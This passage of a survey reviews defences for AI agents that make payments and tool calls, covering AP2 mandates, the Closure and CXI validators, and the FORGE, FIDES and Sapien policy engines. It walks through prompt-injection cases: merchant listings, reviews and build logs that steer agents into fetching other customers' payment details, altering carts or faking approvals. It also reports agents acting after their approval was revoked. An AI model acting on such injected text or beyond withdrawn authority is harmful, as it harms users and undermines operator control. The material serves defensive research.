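This link between a request and a person's approval matters more for payments than for most other actions. Google introduced AP2 in 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods in a particular checkout, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for those goods. Each mandate begins in an open form, which Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says captures the user's goals and constraints before there is a specific cart. The closed form authorises one finalised purchase.

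If the user is present, the merchant signs the finished checkout and the user approves it on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. If the user will be away, they approve open mandates in advance, which specify the user's constraints and the key the agent will use. For example, a mandate might allow running shoes for up to £100 from either of two shops. The agent later signs the closed mandates with that key, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the constraints. Both closed mandates contain a digest of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart. AP2 requires deterministic code to perform these checks, even if the merchant uses a language model to communicate.

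AP2's designers did not expect agents to be trustworthy. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports that AP2's security document describes preventing prompt injection as "infeasible" and relies on constraints to limit the damage. Someone has to fill in those constraints, but Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present left the field out of both mandates, and AP2's software reports no violation when the list is empty. A validator that failed closed would refuse or ask when a limit is missing.

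### When the agent makes the wrong choice

A mandate can be genuine even if a stranger influenced its contents. Debi and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Whispers of Wealth* that AP2's cryptographic checks don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. Using the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents specify by default, Louck and colleagues later measured the effect of text that merchants write in their product listings.

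Such text led the agent to retrieve another customer's payment details in 90% of attempts, and in 56% it produced a validly signed cart that differed from what the user had been shown. A factual claim, for example about stock, moved the agent from a cheaper displayed product to a more expensive one in 73.3% of attempts. This kind of claim contains no command for a model to recognise and refuse, and the resulting cart matched the listing exactly.

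Louck and colleagues built a validator called A-VIP that removes the customer's identifier from the agent's control, much as Baig and colleagues did with the hotel number, and compares every line of the cart with the listing that the agent saw. These checks blocked the credential lookups and the altered carts without rejecting any legitimate purchase. They could not detect the more expensive product, because nothing in the cart was inconsistent. For that case, A-VIP asks the user to confirm any spending that the mandate did not authorise, and users can avoid needless questions by stating a budget in advance.

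*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) covers AP2 more broadly, cataloguing 48 threats by which part of the protocol's protection fails.

| Family | Threats | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 10 | The mandate's meaning differs from what the user intended |
| Authority spoofing | 9 | A verifier attributes a mandate or receipt to the wrong authority |
| Supply-chain and trust-root subversion | 13 | A participant relies on software, a service or a directory that it should not trust |
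| State-binding failures | 9 | A mandate loses its connection to the conditions under which someone approved it |
| Accountability failures | 7 | The records do not identify who was responsible |

Eight threats were rated high severity in at least one way of deploying AP2. For example, when the shopping agent and the merchant share a tool server, a fault in that server can affect both. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated all eight threats and found that several required no forged signature. In those cases, the failure occurred while an agent was gathering information for a mandate, before there was anything to sign.

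The researchers ran the demonstrations on their own system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their severity ratings assume that the operator has added no defences. One person assigned the original ratings, and eight others applied the same scoring rules to a sample, matching the original severity level in 111 of 120 judgements. This agreement supports the ranking of the threats but does not show how often any of them would succeed against a real shop.

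### From a mandate to a wallet

Even a mandate that states exactly what the user wants may not limit what leaves the user's wallet. When an agent pays with digital tokens, the wallet signs an object separate from the mandate. A contract, which is a program on a blockchain, then processes that object, and the contract's code determines what the signature permits. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a coffee order.

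A user tells a shopping agent to pay a coffee seller at most 25 USDC tokens (about $25) by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit that shows the seller's address, 25 USDC and Friday's date. These details match the instruction, but this type of permit creates an allowance, a standing right to withdraw money. Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit, and the allowance has no end date. Anyone with the seller's key can also send the money to any address, so someone who steals the key next month could take the 25 USDC.

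In that example the total at least stays within 25 USDC, but other objects can allow more than the user approved. A permission for $5 a day allows $35 over a week, even if the user approved a single purchase of $25. If a payment seems to have failed and the agent signs another, each shows the right price, but the recipient may be able to collect both. The amount on the screen limits spending only if the contract enforces it as a cap on the total.

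The researchers therefore compare what the user allowed with everything that a signature makes possible. Their version of a mandate names a blockchain, a token, a set of permitted recipients Y, a maximum total κ and a period from t₀ to t₁. Let ⟦M⟧ be all the sequences of transfers that mandate M allows, and Auth(σ) all those that somebody holding the signed object σ could cause. The object respects the mandate only if

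Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧.

Nobody can list every possible sequence, so their validator, Closure, computes a summary from the signed fields and the rules of the contract that will process them. The summary contains the blockchain, the token, the possible recipients R, the largest possible total A, and the earliest and latest times f and l at which money could move. Closure accepts the object if the blockchain and token match and

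R ⊆ Y, A ≤ κ, and [f, l] ⊆ [t₀, t₁].

For the coffee permit, A is 25, so the amount passes. R includes every address and l has no limit, so Closure refuses the permit and reports the recipient and the time as the reasons. It would accept a different type of authorisation in which the contract itself enforces the seller's address, the 25 USDC and the deadline. Closure skips this comparison and accepts an object if it would create no new permission to move tokens. If Closure does not recognise a contract, it assumes that the contract could send the money anywhere.

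### Closure's results and assumptions

The researchers generated 2,130 wallet objects of 13 types, some correct and some with deliberate faults. They then ran 62,979 short programs against local copies of the contracts, trying to move money in ways the mandate did not allow. The programs succeeded with 1,680 objects, which the researchers counted as unauthorised. Closure accepted none of these and rejected none of the remaining 450.

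Other checks did much worse. Of the unauthorised objects, 265 passed both a comparison of the displayed fields, including the expiry date, and a check against a list of approved addresses. Simulating the intended payment let through 840, partly because creating an allowance does not immediately change any balance. In one run, a permit for 285.09 USDC passed all these checks, and a program spent the money 30 days after the mandate had expired.

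The researchers also tested a model of the verification step in x402, a protocol for paying with tokens over the web, on the 780 unauthorised objects to which it applied. It accepted 120 of them when the payment requirements came from the user's mandate, and 690 when the requirements came from the merchant. Checking an object against a record offers little protection if the party under suspicion supplies the record.

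Closure's two zeros hold within a model that makes several assumptions:

- The mandate is correct. Someone has to translate a shop's name and a price in dollars into a payment address and an amount of a token, and Closure would not notice a mistake in that translation.
- The contracts that Closure recognises behave as their published code specifies.
- The wallet has no other standing permissions, apart from approvals of a few recognised contracts that move money only after a further signature.
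- An ordinary transfer takes effect as soon as the wallet signs and sends it. On a real blockchain it can wait, and it has no expiry date. The researchers therefore advise wallets to refuse ordinary transfers when the mandate has a deadline.
- Two signatures for one purchase are separate payments, and neither gives the other any additional power.

The definition of an unauthorised transfer is also strict, since it includes a seller's withdrawal to another address, such as the seller's own exchange account. When the researchers allowed such withdrawals, 60 objects changed from unauthorised to authorised, and Closure again made no errors.

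The same team wrote Closure and the programs that tested it, so the same misunderstanding could have affected both. As a partial safeguard, they let a testing tool compose its own sequences of actions for 71 of the objects. The tool found a violation in 49 of the 56 unauthorised objects and in none that Closure had accepted. The objects were generated rather than collected from real wallets, so the zeros are not an error rate for everyday use. Some of the contracts also contained substitute components.

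In two trial checkouts with x402's own client software, a 25 USDC purchase went through on both routes. Closure refused to sign a 25 USDC payment to a different recipient. It also refused to sign a 26 USDC payment to the right shop, although the client's own limit was 40 USDC.

Closure takes the mandate as given, so it cannot catch the choice of a more expensive product in Louck and colleagues' experiment. If a false claim about stock leads an agent to choose a more expensive coffee from the right seller, and the price stays under 25 USDC, every transfer is within the mandate. To flag that purchase, a validator would need information about which text influenced the choice.

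## Context-to-Execution Integrity, a validator that checks the source of each field

Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), a design Igor Santos-Grueiro published in July 2026, records what influenced each part of a tool call that carries authority. Just before a call runs, the validator checks where those parts came from, what the call would do, and whether the agent had authority to make a call at all.

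### Authority laundering and five kinds of state

CXI intervenes when a value from text written by strangers would decide something that only an authorised person or policy may decide, such as who receives a payment. It still lets the agent read that text, because a coding agent, for example, can't repair a failing build without reading the build's log. It doesn't check whether the text looks malicious.

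Santos-Grueiro calls this failure authority laundering. The term fits because when the order number from Leo's review reaches the refund tool, nothing shows that it came from Leo. Summaries can also hide a value's source. If an agent summarises a stranger's comment and the summary contains the word "approved", the approval still comes from the stranger.

CXI sorts whatever bears on a tool call into five kinds of state:

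| Kind of state | Meaning | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted state | Information that the policy accepts as authority on a particular matter | The user's request, or the repository's current contents |
| Writable context | Anything that an attacker could have written or influenced | A build log or a public issue |
| Typed release | One value from writable context that trusted code has checked and cleared for one field | A file path, cleared for the field that names the file to edit |
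| Opaque data | Text that the agent passes along as evidence, without authority | A log excerpt in a comment |
| Protected field | A part of the call that helps determine its effect | The tool, the operation, the file path or the approval status |

Trusted state is evidence only about the subject it covers. For example, the validator can use the repository's contents to check whether a file exists, but not whether a maintainer has approved a release.

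A value gets labels from the sources that influenced it as well as those it was copied from. If text in a log leads the agent to pick one of two file names from the repository, the choice carries the log's label even though the name came from a trusted source. A summary inherits the labels of everything in the model's input when it was written, and a value that the agent retrieves from memory keeps its earlier labels. A tool's output counts as writable context unless the policy specifies otherwise, and so does any text of unknown origin.

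### One rule for fields and one for calls

Let v be the value of a protected field f, and Π(f) everything that may have influenced v. The validator accepts the field only if

MayInfluence(a, f) for every a in Π(f), and Authorises(a, v) for at least one a in Π(f).

Raw writable context fails the first condition for every protected field, so content from it can reach those fields only as a typed release. A field fails the second condition if all its sources are permitted but none of them authorises its specific value.

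Each call also needs an invocation capability, because valid fields don't establish that the call should happen or be repeated. This capability is a ticket that covers a particular tool and operation within the current task and limits things such as retries and timing. The policy must allow every influence on the decision to make the call. A stranger's text must not start a call, repeat it, schedule it or add it to a batch.

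The two rules catch different attacks on the shop. Leo's order number fails the field rule because it came from a review. A malicious review that targets whatever order Mara has open passes the field rule, since the shop takes that number from its own records, but it fails the call rule because nobody entitled to a refund requested one.

### Six steps to admission

The validator is ordinary code, with no language model in it. It works through a proposed call in this order:

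1. It converts the call to canonical form, using a trusted snapshot of whatever the call would change, such as the repository at a particular commit. It refuses malformed calls.
2. It applies the field rule to every protected field. A field that the policy doesn't classify, or whose source records are missing or out of date, leads to a refusal.
3. It verifies evidence of how the model or its host produced each field, if the policy requires such evidence.
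4. If the call contains something that another program will interpret, such as a patch or a database query, it checks that trusted code has authorised the resulting effect.
5. It looks for the one invocation capability that covers this call. If it finds none, or finds several and the policy has no rule for choosing, it refuses.
6. It spends that capability in a ledger, which records the expenditure against a digest of this exact action and returns a lease. Only a call with the lease reaches the tool.

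Let m be the complete description of the action. The steps together enforce

Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m).

All three conditions must hold for the same m, so an attacker can't combine the approved fields of one action with the ticket for another. The validator consumes the ticket last, so a call that fails an earlier step doesn't use it up.

### A file path from a build log

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing build in a project that accepts outside contributions. The build log names a file where a test failed. Contributors can influence what the build prints, so the entire log is writable context.

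The agent extracts the path and proposes to edit the file. The path still counts as writable context after extraction. Trusted code then resolves it against the repository snapshot and checks that it lies within the part of the project that the task may change. If it does, the code issues a typed release, which records the value's type (a file path), its source, the check it passed, and its permission to fill the file-path field of this action under the current policy. The validator finds the release among the field's sources and accepts the field.

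The agent may also quote the log in a comment explaining its repair, where the excerpt is opaque data. If a second agent later reads the comment and proposes to act on it, the excerpt counts as writable context again, so passing text through a comment doesn't make it trusted.

Suppose the log also says that a maintainer has approved the change, and the agent copies "approved" into the approval-status field. A schema would accept the word, but CXI refuses it because its only source is the log. A release for that field requires a reference to an approval in a system the policy trusts, tied to the approver and to this action, and log text cannot supply one.

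The log might instead lead the agent to propose a deployment tool. The validator also refuses this, because the release authorises only a file path, not the choice of a tool or operation, and the build-repair task includes no invocation capability for deployment. The validator would reject even the approved path if the agent put it in the field that specifies what the build system runs.

A typed release doesn't guarantee that the path is correct, so someone who can influence the log can still steer the agent towards a different file within the permitted area. As with Leong's folder tokens, the protection depends on how small that area is.

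### Authorising an effect

The path determines where the agent makes its edit, but the edit itself is a patch that another program interprets. Approving the text of a patch or command has the weakness that Li found in shell checks. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) counts five hops between the command a model writes and the program that acts on it: the encoding of the tool call, the software that wraps the command, the shell, the interface for starting programs, and the program's reading of its arguments. A hop can change the command, for instance by dropping an argument or splitting it in two.

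CXI uses exact-effect authorisation. For each kind of payload, trusted code called an adapter works out what the receiving system would do with it, and the authorisation covers that effect.

| Payload | What the authorisation covers |
|---|---|
| Patch | The change from a particular commit, including file paths, old and new contents, permissions, links and renames |
| Database query | The parsed statement and its parameters, the database's structure, the role that runs the query, and what it may write |
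| Shell command | Arguments, environment and working directory that trusted code has filled in, with limits on files, network and processes |

Including the environment addresses the weakness behind Cursor's January flaw, in which an earlier command changed a setting that a harmless command later read. Shell text from writable context never runs. Instead, the agent can request a permitted kind of command, and trusted code writes it.

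A manifest combines the approvals. It records the canonical action, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, the snapshot, the policy and adapter versions, and digests of the authorisations for the fields, the effect and the call. The ledger consumes the capability against a digest of this manifest. If anyone changes a character of the patch after validation, the digest no longer matches and the call fails. The call also fails if the agent submits the same patch against a different commit, because the patch could have a different effect there. Software that repairs a malformed protected field voids the approval and has to obtain a new one.

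In Santos-Grueiro's design, the operator supplies validators that decide which effects are acceptable, and CXI makes sure that the effect they accepted is the one that runs. The adapter doesn't judge the quality of the patch.

### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can match an action exactly and still have lapsed by the time the action takes effect. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories from the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen left out. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem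 is elsewhere.

In the same work, Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which a system's owner withdrew an approval, or changed a fact the approval depended on, partway through. The prompt told the models to act only while the approval and its conditions held. When the models got no notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. When a notice accompanied the change, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, still went ahead in 15 and 10 runs under the notice condition, although in most of Qwen's 15 the model submitted its own change before any notice could arrive.

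A notice doesn't help if the approval disappears after the agent's last check. The follow-up design therefore has the system that makes the change recheck the authorisation in the same indivisible step. It also requires one complete justification, not parts taken from different approvals. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. The approval for version 7 is still live, but the approval for version 8 has been revoked. A validator that checks separately for "a live approval" and "an approval for the current version" could find both and accept the change, although nobody currently approves it.

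Santos-Grueiro tested the recheck on coding agents that repaired real bugs and then published the result. After approval was silently revoked, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 runs if the release service checked only the code's version. They published to production in none of the 12 runs when the service also checked the approval. In 11 of those runs, the agent instead released its code to a staging area for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested.

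### Schemas and partial designs

The original CXI evaluation began with 192 cases that compared no checking, a schema and the full validator:

| Set-up | Use of malicious tools | Legitimate calls accepted | Unauthorised execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Schema only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CXI | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The schema limited the agent to the intended tools, but strangers' values still filled the protected fields in every case. A strict schema like Oswal's would not have helped, because the values were in fields that the schema defines. The 100% rate reflects a schema's inability to check where values come from and does not estimate how often attacks succeed in use.

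Santos-Grueiro separately measured how often the models themselves chose an unauthorised action over an authorised one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 196 of 300 adversarial cases. Adding the field policy to the prompt reduced this to 67, which still left 67 proposals for the validator to refuse. For models hosted by their providers, the same addition reduced the count from 85 of 400 to none.

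A further comparison used 20 attack cases and simplified versions of other designs:

| Design | Attacks rejected, of 20 | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Check each argument's source according to its role | 12 | Unauthorised calls, and evidence with no tie to the action |
| Permissions for individual fields, without a ledger of calls | 10 | Failures of invocation authority |
| Separate reading and writing stages with a ledger, but no field check | 8 | Releases in the wrong field, substituted evidence, returning opaque data and harmful payloads |
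| Full CXI | 20 | None |

CXI also accepted all six legitimate cases, as did the first of the simplified designs. The comparison is good evidence that each component catches something the others miss. It doesn't show how CXI ranks against finished rival systems, because Santos-Grueiro built approximations of their mechanisms rather than running the systems themselves.

The design that rejected 12 attacks approximates PACT, which *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) had presented in May. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A validator that makes one decision for the whole call must either block this ordinary request or risk letting the page change the recipient. PACT gives each argument a role, such as target, command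 or content, and sets a different trust requirement for each role. FIDES and FORGE also track the flow of information through agents.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that PACT doesn't cover attacks in which the agent chooses a dangerous tool and fills it with trusted values. CXI's invocation capability is meant to stop these attacks. Santos-Grueiro ran a separate sandbox test with six unsafe actions. The approximation of PACT missed two of them, a harmful patch and an unauthorised retry, while CXI blocked all six.

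### Repository tasks and AgentDojo

The largest live test of a coding agent comprised 400 episodes in software repositories. The agent finished the task safely in 231 of them, or 58%, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call. The other 169 episodes divide as follows:

- In 73, the validator couldn't parse the model's output as an action.
- In 61, the output was well formed, but the proposed effect had no authorisation.
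- In 35, an authorised change ran but did not complete the task.

The 35 are unsurprising, since a bad repair can pass a permission check as easily as a good one. The 61 are harder to interpret, because refusing a patch protects the project if the patch goes too far but deprives it of a repair if the validators are too narrow.

Like Leong's trials, the 400 episodes tested whether the parts work together as designed. A correct implementation should produce no escapes, meaning actions that run without the authority the validator requires. The episodes could not reveal a mistake in the policy if the scoring also used that policy.

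Two smaller tests measured usefulness. In 100 prepared workflows with 270 steps, the validator let every legitimate step through and refused the same values when they arrived as raw writable context. In an audit of 40 representative tasks, it let all 40 through, and 29 met their requirements without further review. The other 11 had ordinary defects, such as missing tests or outdated status information.

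Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 episodes of the AgentDojo benchmark under six defence conditions, with 1,739 model calls, and counted 199 safe completions. The resulting 28% completion rate covers all six conditions, not CXI alone. In the conditions that required exact-effect authorisation, the validator checked 306 field records and issued 204 leases, each for an authorised effect. No escape occurred in these conditions either.

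Fan and colleagues' AgentDojo results show more clearly how source checks affect the completion of ordinary tasks. They used all 97 of the benchmark's ordinary tasks and its 27 injection tasks. On the three models they considered strongest, PACT stopped every attack, and the agents completed between 38.1% and 46.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% without a defence. But without any defence, two of these models had already withstood 26 of the 27 attacks, and the third had withstood 24. The evidence that PACT improves security therefore rests on one to three attacks per model, and is weaker than the evidence that it reduces task completion.

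### Who writes the policy

Somebody has to write the policy that CXI enforces, and the evaluation shows how much work that takes. For 24 kinds of operation, Santos-Grueiro classified 149 fields, of which 85 were protected, and wrote 141 tests for the validators. An initial audit of the policies found 18 problems. Some payloads lacked the label that would have sent them to an adapter, some releases did not name a destination field, and some approvals relied on natural language. The final audit found nothing that ruled out using the policies in the evaluation, but Santos-Grueiro notes that policies written by other people would still need review.

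Checking a record for internal consistency cannot reveal what it omits. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points out that a record of who holds authority in an organisation can be coherent and correctly signed, yet leave out someone whose consent the organisation should have required. Likewise, if the shop's policy doesn't say that refunds above £200 need a manager's approval, CXI will admit a £240 refund without it.

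A later design, *AID-Guard* (2026), gives the user part of this job. A model may draft the permissions for a task, but they take effect only after a trusted screen shows the user every field that carries authority and the user signs the result. Each security-relevant value in a later call must match either a constant that the user approved or a verified record of its source. This helps when the user knows what the task should permit. The system's maintainers still have to define what each operation does, and a wrong definition would mislead the user and make the validator's checks unreliable.

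The policy must also cover every route to an effect. Santos-Grueiro makes no claim about routes that bypass the validator, and there are many possible ones, including helper programs, alternative clients, installation scripts, generated files, and bots that read comments. The developers of Cline had not treated their project's shared cache as a route. The problem grows when an agent operates a whole computer, because it may be able to cause the same effect by clicking a button, typing a command or calling a web service. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes an inventory of all these entry points and tests the design by deliberately leaving some out. The guarantee covers only the routes declared in the inventory.

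### How well anyone can know the source

*Conflux* (2026), a related design, calls accurate provenance its "most contestable assumption", and the evidence on automatic labelling supports this concern. When software assigned PACT's labels on 20 real tools, it identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and a value's source 77.4% of the time. Fan and colleagues found that mistakes about roles led to false refusals, while mistakes about sources mainly affected tasks that carried web content into email.

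CXI requires conservative tracking, which counts anything that might have influenced a value, so errors tend to cause refusals rather than let smuggled values through. In an ordinary agent, though, CXI would refuse nearly everything. Once a build log is in the model's context, it may have influenced every word the model writes afterwards, including a recipient's address that the model copied correctly from the user.

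CXI avoids this by having the model write protected fields without access to the log. In the strictest version, the host prepares a fresh prompt for each protected field, containing only trusted state, releases valid for that field, and any approved fields it depends on. The model writes only that field's value, and ordinary code assembles the call from the separate values.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model can gather evidence from inside the model. Language models use attention scores to determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The host can set the scores for blocked text to minus infinity, so those tokens contribute nothing directly. In tests, four such models each wrote 768 protected fields without direct access to the blocked text. This check is weaker than a fresh prompt, because the model may have written other words after reading the blocked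 text, and those words can carry its influence. CXI has stricter checks for that case, but Santos-Grueiro does not claim that they establish complete independence inside the model.

The provider of a hosted model doesn't expose attention scores or stored intermediate results, so CXI uses separate requests. In one request, the model extracts facts from the log, and trusted code decides which of them to release. In a later request, which contains only trusted state and valid releases, the model writes a protected field. The host can prove what it sent, but not what happened on the provider's servers. When Santos-Grueiro applied this version to 800 archived proposals from hosted models, it blocked all 85 unsafe ones. Those proposals tested whether the validator handles such models' output correctly, but provided no evidence about the providers' internal processing.

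This gap probably matters less for most operators than it first appears. Text that is absent from a request could affect the answer only through a fault at the provider, such as mixing up the stored data of two requests. A compromised host is a greater danger, because it could falsify the source records for either kind of model. The extra requests also take time. Full requests in the hosted AgentDojo tests took between 9 and 15 seconds, while preparing the attention blocks for an open-weight model took a fraction of a millisecond.

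### What a release can't check

Even with complete source records, the validators that issue typed releases can confirm only limited facts, such as that a file exists or that a supplier is in the company's directory. They cannot confirm that the agent had a good reason to choose that file or supplier. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) lists the integrity of an agent's judgement as a separate condition from the integrity of its data. Under this condition, changing something irrelevant to the task must not change the agent's decision. For example, an agent reviewing a scientific paper should not rate it higher because the paper contains a remark unrelated to the research.

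A false claim about stock that leads an agent to a more expensive coffee is even harder to catch, because availability is relevant to the purchase. CXI would record that the seller's listing influenced the product field. But a shopping agent has to choose from sellers' listings, so any workable policy will release product numbers from them, perhaps after checking the price against the user's limit. Both coffees cost less than 25 USDC, so the policy would release either one. It could require the user to confirm each product the agent picks from a listing, but that would flag every honest purchase as well as this one.

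## Written policies and validators with machine-checked proofs

CXI's protection depends on its written policy. With a policy engine, people write the rules separately and in advance, ordinary software gathers facts about each proposed call, and the engine uses both to decide whether the call may run. The agent's model has no part in this decision, though it can propose a different call after a refusal.

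### Rules, facts and a verdict

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe an engine called FORGE. It holds each tool call before it runs and collects facts about what the call would do, which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced it, and who is logged in. The operator adds facts about the organisation, such as which files are secret. The rules are in Datalog, a language that programmers first used for querying databases. One of them is

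ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a) ⇒ Deny(a).

FORGE refuses an action that sends something outside the organisation, carries sensitive data, and was influenced by untrusted content. To track this influence, it marks an event as tainted if the event is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. The second condition applies recursively, so FORGE can trace the influence of an untrusted document through a summary to an email that quotes the summary.

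A denial overrides any rule that allows the same action. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default the operator chose. Datalog always finishes and gives the same answer for the same facts. In one test with 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond.

### Labelling the context or tracing each argument

Policy engines differ in what they do after an agent has read a stranger's text. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, labels everything in the agent's context. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. Data from several sources gets the stricter combination, written ⊔. For integrity,

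T ⊔ U = U.

For confidentiality, only readers allowed to see every source may read data that combines them. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

As with CXI's labels, one untrusted web page taints everything the model proposes afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two rules that FIDES then applies. A consequential call may run if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. A call that sends data may also run from a tainted context if every recipient is already allowed to read the data.

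Palumbo and colleagues wrote a different policy for FORGE that examines where each argument came from. It checks whether the user's request asked for the kind of effect the action would have, and whether the action's target came from that request or from the operator's records. Untrusted text elsewhere in the context does not determine the result.

Suppose Mara asks the shop's agent to summarise what reviewers say about the lamp's switch and to cancel her order, number 5512. The agent reads the reviews and then proposes the cancellation. FIDES's rules treat the context as tainted by the reviews, so the validator refuses the call or refers it to a person. FORGE's policy allows the call because Mara asked for a cancellation and supplied the number. If a planted review had led the agent to propose cancelling a different order, FORGE would have refused the call because the number would have come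 from the review.

FORGE gives the better answer here, but FIDES would do better if the request changed slightly. Suppose Mara wants to cancel her order only if other buyers report a faulty switch. The facts that FORGE checks stay the same, so it still allows the call, and Leo can get her order cancelled by posting a false complaint. FIDES refuses the call, although it would also refuse if the complaints were genuine.

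An agent using FIDES can avoid some of these refusals, for example by cancelling Mara's order before reading any reviews. FIDES can also store a tool's result in a variable hidden from the main model, which keeps the context clean until the model needs the contents. A second model, with no tools and a fixed answer format, can extract details from the variable.

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia has access to the labels and rules, so it can account for them when it plans, and it can ask the user to endorse a whole document as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. But an endorsement covers the whole document, so if the email also contained hidden text like that in the October invoices,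 the user would endorse that text too.

### FORGE on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues implemented both policies in FORGE and tested them with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. They ran each set-up five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after every batch of tool results.

| Set-up | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed during an attack | Attacks that had their effect |
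|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

FORGE's policy completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks as FIDES's and was about equally secure. But the test used AgentDojo's standard agent, so it applied FIDES's rules without the variables that make them easier to work within. Costa and colleagues had found that, with policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. Kolluri and colleagues object to this kind of comparison in general because it counts a refused call as a failure when a person could have approved it, while the unguarded agent never needs approval.

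A plain list of permitted tools (second row) stopped most of the attacks and let the agent complete more tasks than either policy did. Reducing the attack success rate from 3.1% to 0.2% justifies losing another tenth of the ordinary tasks only where a successful attack would do serious damage. The attacks followed one standard pattern and did not adapt to either policy.

Some requests need rules that check more than where a value came from. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the identifiers of the right file and the wrong ones all come from the same listing. FORGE's policy therefore computes the largest file from the listing and requires the agent's choice to match. An agent could still list the files again after the deletion and delete the new largest file, so Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that refuses the call if the largest file in any listing the agent has seen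 is a different one.

The written policies did not cover every case. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants the highest-rated hotel in Paris under a price limit for certain dates. In the injected text, the attacker asks for the most expensive hotel on the same dates. The policy had no rule about hotel prices or ratings, and the hotel was in the trusted catalogue, so FORGE allowed the booking in three runs, all in the version of the test without the repeated request.

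### Who writes the rules

Operators can write FORGE's rules by hand or have a language model translate them from prose. Palumbo and colleagues check that a translation covers every requirement and adds no others. They translated the rules of two simulated customer-service desks from τ²-bench, one for an airline and one for a shop. With FORGE enforcing the rules, the average share of tasks that agents completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. FORGE explained each refusal, and agents often found a permitted way to finish the task.

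*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the drafting. A model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for a situation that the draft would permit but a stated safety property forbids. Administrators confirm the final version. The solver can find violations only of stated properties. During use, a model still supplies some of the facts, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source, so a deterministic rule can rely on a wrong fact.

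FORGE and ActGov both fix their general rules before the user makes a request, which may be too early for a general-purpose assistant. A fixed rule that allows sending money would permit theft when the user has only asked for a summary of the inbox, and a rule that forbids it would block a refund the user has asked for.

### Sapien's policy for each request

In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a new policy for every request. The model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It finishes the policy before the agent reads any untrusted content, so text planted in that content cannot influence the policy.

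The policy describes permitted sequences of calls. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. Under the policy, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to someone who appears as a sender in the past week's transactions, and only in the amount listed. A stranger can still influence the data Sapien applies these conditions to, but can't change the conditions.

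Some requests tell the agent to follow instructions in a document. If a user says "do the tasks on my to-do list" and gives a web address, the first policy permits only fetching that page. Sapien then has the model write a second policy from the page's contents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's wishes, since the user delegated the choice of tasks to the page. But anyone who can edit the page can also influence the second policy.

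A language model answers a yes-or-no question for each condition that code cannot test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attack that causes a wrong answer can bypass only that condition, and the limits on tools, order and recipients still apply.

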